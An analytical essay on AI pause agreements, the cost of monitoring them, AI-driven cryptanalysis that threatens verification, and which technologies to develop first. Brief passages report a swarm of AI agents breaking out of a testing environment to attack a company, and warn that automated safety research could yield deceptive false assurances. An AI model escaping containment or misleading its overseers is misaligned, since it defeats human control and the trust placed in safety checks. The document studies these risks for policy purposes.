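Gan asks how much monitoring an agreement needs and how long two countries would be willing to pay for it. The paper uses the same 18-month development scenario as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, but adds a rival six months behind the leader.

The rival advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by picking up the leader's ideas. The second process closes a fraction *δ* of the gap *G* each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows. If the leader stops and the rival's own research speed stays constant, the rival catches up after:

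*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

At the start, the rival gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. In the full model, where research accelerates, the rival needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, which is twice its original lag.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but they keep installing new chips. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later in the pause catches up faster, and its rival has less time to notice and respond.

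In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time and 1.0 if it does. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of the rival responding in time is at least 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. The less time inspectors have, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32 percent. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from pausing together instead of racing.

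| Months into the pause | Months the rival needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the cost of monitoring passes 1.5. The AI Futures Project's pause would last 60 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. With a two-month delay in responding to cheating, the agreement ends at month 10.9. If it also requires the rival to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this, it lasts until month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable.

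Agreements are harder to reach when the rival has as much computing power as the leader. Such a rival, starting six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. The two countries wouldn't sign at the original monitoring cost but might at half that cost, so cheaper verification could determine whether they reach an agreement.

The dates depend heavily on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When the paper uses the scenario's own estimates of danger instead, an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The agreement can't start earlier because a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. The example also assumes that briefly overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the simulation, a rival that cheats from the start gets ahead during the 36-month pause, but the leader still reaches the final stage first. A rival that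 cares only about finishing first therefore wouldn't benefit from cheating.

In this model, the response time shrinks because computing power grows, so a treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep the response time from shrinking. But inspectors would then have to find undeclared chips, which is what cryptography does worst. Finding only some of them wouldn't help much. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of computing power, so a country that hid 56 percent of its research computers would keep 75 percent of its research speed. Gan calculates that it would then catch up in 13.5 months instead of 12.

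### Policies without an agreement

Gan also compares the leader's options for acting alone while its rival races. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe under each, with a pause by both countries for comparison. The first figure assumes that all danger ends when one country completes its development, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone. The second assumes that the other country continues and remains dangerous.

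| Policy | Danger ends with the first country | Both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Compute floors (5% for capability research, 25% for safety) | 41% | 86% |
| Leader cuts capability research to 2.5% of its computing | 57% | 83% |
| Leader moves computing from customers to safety | 57% | 99% |
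| Leader pauses for 12 months and serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader does research with older AI models | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The risk ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe by about ten points when there is no rival, but raises it from 80 to 97 percent when there is one. The ceiling slows the leader late in development and lets the rival catch up when both have their most dangerous systems.

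The ranking depends on when the danger ends. The leader's pause with safety research is the best one-sided policy in the first column, but in the second it does worse than the compute floors and the cut to 2.5 percent. It also leaves the leader with no time to respond by the end. If better security at the leader's laboratories halved the speed at which the rival picked up ideas, the leader could pause for 15.2 months, and the chance of catastrophe in the first column would fall from 29 to 18 percent.

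### What if AI changes cryptography first?

AI may weaken some of the cryptography behind these methods before any country relies on them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The model also improved an attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the HAWK attack took 60 hours and cost $100,000, after human experts had reviewed the scheme for more than two years.

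Larger results followed on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position. It is the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM already protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

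Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them more efficient. One of the papers gives a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the repeating blocks get larger. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

A panel of cryptographers reviewed the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack is far from breaking either standard. Even against the smallest versions, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, and the best earlier attacks need much less computation. The new algorithm's advantage also comes from larger blocks, while the standards gain strength by adding more blocks of a fixed size. But the panel expects the attack to improve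 and doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards in practice. It recommends continuing the move to the standards, choosing the highest security level possible and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics.

On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

The older cryptography that the standards are meant to replace may be at more immediate risk. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, identifies the affected cryptography as elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet,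 and suspects that American intelligence has known of the weakness for years. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, discusses rumours of an attack on 256-bit curves, but as of 5 December nobody had published one that works in practice.

### Does the Exponential Time Hypothesis matter?

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a later, simpler refutation.

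None of the verification methods relies directly on the hypothesis. Their designers assume that particular problems are hard at particular sizes, while the hypothesis is about how hard 3-SAT becomes as the puzzles grow without limit.

Hash functions show the difference. Anyone can turn finding a file with a given SHA-256 hash into a 3-SAT puzzle with, say, 50,000 variables. Guessing files takes about 2^256 attempts, so to beat guessing, a solver would have to finish a puzzle with *n* variables in fewer than about 2^(0.005*n*) steps. The refutation implies that solvers can be that fast on large enough puzzles, but not that 50,000 variables is large enough.

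Other researchers have used the refutation's methods, though. The Slovak news brief *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, by kjfriedo, describes an algorithm by a team in Bochum that attacks elliptic curves in about 2^(*c* × *b*/(log *b*)^¼) steps, where *b* is the size of the curve in bits and *c* is an unknown constant. The best general attack on a common 256-bit curve previously took about 2^128 steps. With logarithms to base 2, the new formula gives 2^152 steps if *c* is 1, which is slower than the old attack, but 2^76 if *c* is one half, which would leave the curve badly insecure. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether 256-bit curves are safe.

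In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive a similar attack on some structured lattices. Smart presents it as a mathematical exposition and does not claim it is practical.

### Which verification methods are exposed?

| Method | What it relies on | Effect of the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitments and sampled recomputation | hash functions | no known effect |
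| Zero-knowledge proofs based on hashes | hash functions | no known effect |
| Zero-knowledge proofs based on elliptic curves | elliptic curves | faster attack in theory, practical cost unknown |
| Proofs and commitments based on structured lattices | structured lattices | faster quantum attack in theory, far from practical |
| Trusted hardware and chip location | digital signatures, often from elliptic curves | depends on the signature |

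Someone who broke the elliptic curves behind a commitment could open it to a different model from the one they committed to. Someone who broke a signature scheme could make a forbidden chip look like an approved one.

These attacks would affect past evidence less than they affect old encrypted messages. A spy can store an encrypted message and read it years later, when a better attack exists, but a proof that inspectors checked before anyone knew how to forge it remains good evidence. Commitments that developers make now and open years later, as a long agreement might require, are more vulnerable, so hash functions are the safer choice for those.

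Design mistakes may be a bigger danger than new attacks on the underlying mathematics. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published cryptographic schemes. One was a lattice-based commitment scheme that let the committer open a commitment to any message, which would make it useless for verification. In every case the flaw was in the scheme itself, and the attacks did not break the hard problem beneath it. Verification systems for AI are new and complicated, so they probably contain similar mistakes. Governments could use similar agents to look for these mistakes before signing an agreement.

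CIRG recommends designing systems so that people can replace a broken cryptographic scheme quickly. This is easier in software than in hardware, because a signing key built into a chip may be impossible to change. If chipmakers want inspectors to be able to rely on today's chips during a pause in the 2030s, they should include a second signature scheme based only on hash functions. Such schemes already exist.

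## If advanced AI comes first, what order is left to choose?

By late 2026, AI was far ahead of most of the technologies that some writers wanted to come first. AI systems were proving major theorems, while embryo selection offered a gain of only a few IQ points, speech implants were slower than talking, and nobody had mapped a whole mouse brain.

AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. That measures effort, so it doesn't mean that research went four times as fast. The agents' abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November they could complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs,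 but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running models.

If no other transformative technology is likely to arrive before advanced AI, people may be able to influence mainly the order of developments within AI. They could try to develop some abilities sooner, or encourage wide adoption of certain uses of AI before more dangerous ones become possible.

### A century of progress in a decade

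*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The paper estimates that if trends continued until AI research effort matched human effort, AI effort would then grow at least 25-fold a year. More efficient models would account for a factor of 10, and additional chips for a factor of 2.5.

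Growth could be even faster if AI improved its own software, but this feedback loop might die out. The first successful office photocopier probably helped Xerox's engineers design the next one slightly faster, and the effect ended there. The loop would keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that AI would meet this condition.

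They expect the speed-up to be greatest in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science. Drug development would gain less because it needs slow experiments. AI would therefore change the order in which other technologies arrive. Cryptographic verification could come much sooner, since most of it is mathematics and software, though the chips would take longer. The benefits of genetic enhancement would still have to wait for children to grow up.

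Human decisions wouldn't speed up nearly as much. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the century at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

### Which problems can wait?

People can concentrate on aligning AI and leave another problem to it only if aligned superintelligence arrives before that problem does lasting harm and while the solution is still available. Curing a rare disease meets both conditions, although some patients would die in the meantime. Alignment itself can't wait for an aligned superintelligence, but weaker AI systems may help with it.

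MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that several other problems can't wait either. Early AI systems might help people build new weapons, or help whoever controls them seize power, before a superintelligence could offer protection. Some solutions also have a deadline. Rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the eventual winner would have much less reason to agree. Slow institutions also need to start changing early, because an AI adviser can't help a government whose rules prevent officials from using it.

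### Safety research before capability research

The most obvious order to aim for is automating safety research before capability research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. A system that can propose a training method, run the experiment and interpret the results can use those skills to make a model either less deceptive or better at coding.

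Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates the work that AI might take over:

- Empirical research, which means designing and running experiments.
- Conceptual research, which means working out what alignment requires and how to measure it.
- Direct work on particular systems, such as checking their training data for problems.

Cotton-Barratt thinks that automating empirical alignment research takes nearly the same abilities as automating capability research. Automated empirical alignment research should therefore arrive at about the same time anyway, so speeding it up isn't a priority. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress to train on.

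There is already good evidence on the empirical part. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known alignment problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a fix for one problem, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its score on safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve the results.

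However, all ten problems already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to open-ended research, and they didn't test whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Eight hours is also a short time to invent a training method.

The simple race model shows why this limitation matters. In that model, safety work takes 30 years and capability work takes 20. Suppose that half of the safety work and four fifths of the capability work has easily measured results, and that AI speeds up those portions tenfold.

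| What AI speeds up | Years of safety work | Years of capability work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 20 |
| Measurable work, tenfold | 16.5 | 5.6 |
| Also the remaining safety work, fourfold | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Also the remaining capability work, fourfold | 5.3 | 2.6 |

Automating measurable work leaves safety further behind in relative terms, because a larger share of capability work is measurable. Safety finishes first only if AI also helps with the conceptual work and that help doesn't speed up capability work too. If the remaining work in both fields sped up equally, it would have to go more than 110 times as fast for safety to catch up. Cotton-Barratt favours automating conceptual research, but acknowledges that doing so could also contribute to dangerous technologies.

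*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that safety researchers should make more of their work measurable by building benchmarks, because laboratories automate capability tasks by turning them into numbers that AI can improve. That would also free people to design new measures and interpret surprising results. But AI would then optimise whatever the benchmarks measure, and Cotton-Barratt warns that if the measures are poor, this could produce worse alignment than following researchers' best judgement about how to train a model.

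*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when work is hard to check, AIs doing safety research could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with mistakes that neither they nor people notice. This could happen even if no AI was trying to sabotage the research. False confidence would encourage people to build the next model, when an obvious failure would have given them a reason to stop. Automated safety research could therefore increase the total risk if it produced reassuring results faster than people learned to check them.

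### Forecasting and deliberation before powerful agents

AI might also help people make better decisions about AI if good tools for forecasting and debate arrived before highly capable agents. A forecasting system could learn from records up to 2015, predict what happened in 2016, check its answers, and repeat the process for each later year. Other systems could check facts, point out manipulation in an argument, or negotiate between rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI negotiators that see both sides' secrets, agree on a deal, and then forget everything except the deal.

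In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Later work suggested that this was mostly because the AI cited relevant facts. That gives truthful systems some advantage over dishonest ones, but probably not an overwhelming one, since a dishonest system can choose misleading facts or invent them.

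The abilities that make these tools useful are also useful for manipulation. A system needs a good model of a rival government to predict how it will respond to an offer, and someone could use the same model to deceive that government. A system that can patiently talk people out of false beliefs might also be able to spread them. People could protect themselves by distrusting all AI arguments, but then they would ignore the good advice too.

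Starting early helps because trust takes time to earn. Nobody can score a one-year forecast until a year has passed, and a government would want to see many scores before relying on the system in a crisis. If the forecasting tools and the agents became available together, officials would know what the agents could do before they knew whether to believe the forecasts. But even a trusted forecast of disaster wouldn't remove the pressure to race.

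### Verified software before automated attacks

Most software contains flaws that let attackers in. Machine-checked proof could rule out whole classes of flaws before AI systems learned to exploit them. Someone writes a precise statement of what a program should do, called a specification, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

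Until recently, proving that software meets its specification took so much labour that it was limited to small, critical programs. In 2009, developers finished such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. seL4 had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, while common operating systems have tens of millions. AI that writes proofs could make it practical to verify much larger programs.

Searching for flaws and fixing them takes less work than proving a program correct, but it gives weaker protection. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and defenders use an AI to find and fix 90 percent of them before attackers search. That leaves 100. An attacker using an equally good but independent tool would find 90 of those. If both sides' tools always missed the same flaws, the attacker would find none until a better tool came out. A proof doesn't have this weakness because it covers every input,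 including those a cleverer attacker might try.

Proving software secure and attacking it still draw on the same ability. When a program has a flaw, an attempt to prove it secure fails, and the point of failure can show an attacker where to look. Defenders have the advantage only if they go first, which is easiest with unreleased software. Old programs are harder, because someone has to work out what they were supposed to do, rewrite the unsafe parts and persuade users to install the new version.

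AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks already exist. Kahn reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra a "critical" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to get that rating. Verified software can no longer arrive before the first of these systems, but it could still arrive before much stronger ones. The most urgent programs to verify are probably those that confine AI agents during training and testing.

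### Does skill at proof carry over to alignment?

AI is now very good at mathematics, but it can't easily prove that an AI system is aligned because the theorem is hard to state.

Even a simple specification can go wrong. Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of numbers and asks for a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that ignores the input and returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input. The checker can't detect the omission, because it checks the proof only against the specification the programmer wrote.

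A specification for a system that has to do what people want is much harder to write. It would need mathematical definitions of the person, what they intend, and which physical events would fulfil that intention. People often can't say what they want even in ordinary language, and they change their minds as they learn more. If a definition left out something important, a dangerous system could provably meet the specification, just as the useless sorting program did.

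Proofs about software also rely on a simplified model of the machine. In 2018, researchers described the Spectre attacks, which steal secrets by exploiting the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. A program proved secure under a model that omits this behavior could still leak information. A proof about an AI system that acts in the world would require a model of the world as well as the chip.

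Proofs can still cover more modest claims about AI systems. They might show that the software around a model allows it to contact only approved computers, or that no command can run without a person's signature. Such limits would reduce the harm an unaligned model could do but wouldn't make the model aligned. They would help only if the approved list was sensible and nobody could trick the person who signs.

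So proof ability would probably transfer well to containment and to the parts of alignment theory that researchers have already stated precisely, but it is a poor guide to progress on the rest. In mathematics, AI has often had a precise conjecture to work on and a checker to test whether it had succeeded. In conceptual alignment research, researchers first have to state the problem that precisely. An AI could suggest definitions of human intentions and look for cases where they fail, but people would still have to judge whether a definition captured what they meant.

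### Hardware before understanding

Another kind of order within AI is whether powerful hardware arrives before people understand how to build AI well. Bostrom argued that fast hardware progress was probably bad for safety because it brings machine intelligence sooner and lets developers succeed through brute force, with less understanding of what they are building.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite trends that show how large this effect could be. The computing power used in the biggest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year. At those rates, effective computing would grow 1,000-fold in about 2.7 years, with algorithms improving only 18-fold. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the same gain would take 6.3 years and would have to come entirely from algorithms.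 It would probably take longer in practice, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

Bostrom also worried about hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that AI can exploit as soon as someone finds the right software. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he feared that AI could improve too quickly for people to respond, that it would be harder to limit how much hardware the AI could reach, and that small projects with little interest in safety would be more likely to succeed. One possible benefit was that a fast transition would make a single power more likely to end up in charge, which he preferred to a world of competing powers.

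Better algorithms don't necessarily bring the understanding that alignment requires. Researchers can find a more efficient way to train a neural network by trying hundreds of variations and still not know what goals the network learns. In a world with slower chips, they might therefore spend the extra years finding more efficient ways to build systems they don't understand.

Safety research also needs hardware. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a year's pause did more good when safety research scaled with computing power.

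Bostrom accepted that earlier hardware had done some good, such as making possible the internet on which people discuss AI risk, but he thought existing computers were already good enough for most such purposes. *Superintelligence 27* questions this, because people in the 1800s could have said the same about their machines. The objection has some force, since few people in 2014 would have predicted that AI agents would be fixing alignment failures by 2026. But we can't infer from the unexpected benefits of earlier hardware whether further improvements will help safety more than capabilities.

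### The 2026 jump in pretraining

Recent data offer a partial test of Bostrom's argument. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures the model's errors on text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

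Pretraining is only part of how developers improve models, so AI capabilities didn't suddenly start improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but says it is possible, since the test sample was small.

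If the jump is real, its cause matters for the hardware argument. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI having sped up the research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and better hardware became available. When the company fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of improvements at once and train several larger models in quick succession. On this account, the jump is a small example of hardware overhang, and of how abruptly progress can resume after a delay. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

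Evidence from Anthropic suggests that software progress can also speed up by itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, although growth in training compute hadn't accelerated. This counts against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without faster growth in hardware. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could limit the speed-up later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (LessWrong, begun in 2024) suggests that the cause may instead have been reinforcement learning. OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic may have got the same boost a year later.

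These explanations have different consequences for policy. If progress depends mainly on unused hardware, slowing the growth of computing power would give safety researchers more time. But if AI is improving its own algorithms, its capabilities could grow faster than researchers' understanding of them, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

A limit on pretraining loss would apply in both cases, because it measures what the model can do rather than how the developer achieved it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on such limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a milestone. This would directly put understanding ahead of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning. According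 to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that laboratories held at a limit would have an incentive to push reinforcement learning harder, and could use the wait to find better training methods. Capabilities might then jump when the limit was lifted and laboratories applied the ideas they had accumulated. Raising the limit in small steps, with a safety milestone at each, would leave less room for a jump.

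## Can anyone tell in advance which technologies reduce risk?

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom listed information technology among the technologies worth pursuing "as vigorously as possible", along with surveillance and ways of increasing intelligence. By 2014 he thought fast hardware progress was probably bad for AI safety. This isn't a complete reversal, because information technology covers more than hardware. But anyone who wants to change the order in which technologies arrive has to make this kind of judgement about which ones reduce risk.

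### Bostrom's 2002 ranking

Bostrom gave several reasons in 2002 for developing superintelligence early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could advise them on policy. It would also speed up nanotechnology, which would shorten the time between the first dangerous self-replicating nanomachines and adequate defences against them. The main reason he gave for developing nanotechnology first was that it would make brain emulation much easier, which would matter if emulation was a safer route to superintelligence than AI.

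Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. That is possible, but a small advantage for attackers wouldn't be enough. Suppose nanotechnology weapons are 10 years away and defences are 20 years away, so the world is vulnerable for 10 years. If superintelligence makes work on both ten times as fast, the vulnerable period shrinks to one year. If it makes work on weapons ten times as fast but only doubles the speed of work on defences, the period is nine years. The period exceeds 10 years only if work on defences speeds up by less than about 1.8 times. In all these cases, however, the period begins nine years sooner, which leaves less time to prepare.

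The claim that people must face AI's dangers anyway is a weaker part of the argument, because the size of those dangers may depend on how much safety work people have done before AI arrives. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made AI's dangers his main subject. He still preferred that AI arrive before nanotechnology, but he no longer treated AI arriving sooner as a clear benefit.

These positions are compatible, because someone can switch from recommending haste to opposing it while still preferring that AI arrive first. In the earlier example, where AI and nanotechnology each carry a 10 percent risk, the benefit of putting AI first disappears if hurrying raises AI's risk above about 18 percent.

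Nielsen suspects that opinion has also changed because of the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge a danger by how easily it comes to mind. If so, today's rankings may look just as dated in 20 years. He is coming to think it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop protective technologies, and calls this "an unsettling prospect".

### Nielsen's examples

Nielsen finds that well-informed people often say a technology is obviously protective or obviously dangerous, but disagree about which.

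The missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States in the 1980s is an example of a defense that could increase risk. Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads and the shield stops 90 percent of those that arrive. If the rival attacks first with all of them, 100 get through. But if the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 900 of the warheads, the rival can launch only 100 in return, and 10 get through. Because the shield is most effective when its owner strikes first, the rival has reason to fear a first strike and may act rashly in a crisis. The danger is much smaller if the rival keeps most of its warheads on submarines that a first strike can't reach.

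Those submarines are also hard to classify, because they can devastate a country but are meant to deter anyone from using nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks whether they reduce risk overall may depend on a country's institutions, military doctrine and relations with other countries.

People disagree about brain-computer interfaces in a similar way. Some expect them to put humans on a more equal footing with AI, while others expect companies or governments to use them to control people.

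Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, could limit global warming. Alan Robock, an expert on particles in the stratosphere, warns that it could also disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten the food supply of a considerable share of the world's population. Nielsen says that Bostrom treated geoengineering as obviously dangerous in 2019, but the advice Nielsen quotes is only against forms that would let "random individuals" drastically change the climate. Someone could accept that advice and still support research under international control.

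Bostrom and Nielsen disagree more clearly about surveillance. Bostrom expected it to reduce risk by making regulations easier to enforce, but he noted that dictators could abuse it, and he wanted citizens to be able to monitor the agencies that watch them. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

The general argument behind these examples runs as follows:

1. A technology's effect on risk depends on who has it, which institutions control it and what other technologies exist.
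2. All of these can change after someone has decided to fund the technology.
3. So nobody can tell from the technology alone whether it will reduce risk, and a funder who guesses wrong may increase it.

Some judgements are still more reliable than others. Nielsen counts fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft as clear successes, and thinks vaccines are protective on balance. A fire-resistant wall works the same way whatever people believe about it, whereas a missile shield's effect on the risk of war depends partly on what a rival fears. Sandberg similarly points out that the direct use of nuclear weapons was obvious, but their effects on international conflict were much harder to predict. Forecasts are probably least reliable when the benefit depends on a long series of human reactions.

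### Karnofsky's doubt about long arguments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a broader doubt in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014). He argued that people who take clear opportunities to do good have a much better record than people who act on uncertain arguments about the far future, even counting only the effects on the far future. His examples of good developments included the steam engine, which he attributed to people pursuing nearer, more tangible goals.

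Karnofsky explained one reason in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A long argument can fail because of a single step that someone has overestimated or forgotten. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's ten-step case for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). Hanson gave each step a probability of 50 to 80 percent. If the steps are independent, the conclusion has an 11 percent chance of being right at 80 percent per step, and about a one in a thousand chance at 50 percent per step.

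The case for funding brain emulation to make AI safer has at least five steps:

1. The money brings emulation much closer.
2. Emulation arrives before advanced AI.
3. The research doesn't produce neuromorphic AI first.
4. The emulations keep humane motives.
5. The emulations then make advanced AI safer.

If the plan's five steps are independent and each has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, the plan has a 33 percent chance of working (0.8^5). If the second step's chance is really 20 percent, the plan's chance falls to 8 percent.

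A 33 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe would still be excellent if failure cost only money. Failure at the first step would waste only the funding, but failure at the third could leave the world with a more dangerous kind of AI. The steps may also not be independent, since a long halt to AI development would make several of them more likely.

Karnofsky's preferred alternative is ordinary good works. In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser agreed that these have a good record. But Brian Tomasik pointed out in a comment on Karnofsky's post that the speed of progress matters in the long run only if it affects how good the future is, and Karnofsky agreed. The record of ordinary progress therefore doesn't show which technology should come first.

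Karnofsky supported some work on distant risks. In 2014 he called reducing global catastrophic risks a promising area for philanthropy, and said that people who understood an ambitious project deeply should pursue it. He later told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that there was "a really good chance" that this is the most important century, notably because of AI. This may be consistent with his earlier view, because he had said that the way to give an argument more weight was to make it less uncertain. Progress in AI since 2014 has removed much of the uncertainty about whether machines could do advanced intellectual work, but it is still unclear which technologies would make them safer.

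### When is a forecast good enough?

Sandbrink and colleagues reply that differential technological development doesn't always require prediction. People need to be able to "anticipate or identify" a technology's effects and to change its timing, and the team finds that both are sometimes possible. For example, governments that support low-emission energy are responding to harm that scientists can already measure. The team thinks differential development can still be useful after a harmful technology has spread widely.

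Waiting for evidence about a technology leaves less opportunity to change it, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. As Sandberg describes it, the people affected by a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most. Waiting also doesn't help against a danger that might kill everyone the first time it appears.

When people do have to predict, the accuracy they need depends on what happens if they are wrong. Suppose a project reduces risk by *g* if the forecast is right and increases it by *h* if the forecast is wrong. Leaving aside the project's cost, it reduces risk on average if the chance that the forecast is right exceeds:

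*h* / (*g* + *h*)

The forecast needs to be more than 50 percent likely to be right if the possible harm equals the possible benefit, more than 80 percent if the harm is four times as large as the benefit, and more than about 9 percent if the harm is a tenth as large. The emulation plan, with its 33 percent chance of success, would meet this threshold only if the harm from failure were less than about half the benefit from success.

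People can reasonably fund air cleaning on a fairly weak forecast. If no pandemic comes, they have wasted some money and perhaps prevented some colds. Hurrying superintelligence requires a much better forecast, because a mistake could be irreversible.

### Defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023) proposed favouring technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. He called this approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. It covers defences against physical attack, disease, cyberattack and false information. Buterin argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead in the right direction. He also thought that delaying technology in general by even a decade would be extremely harmful.

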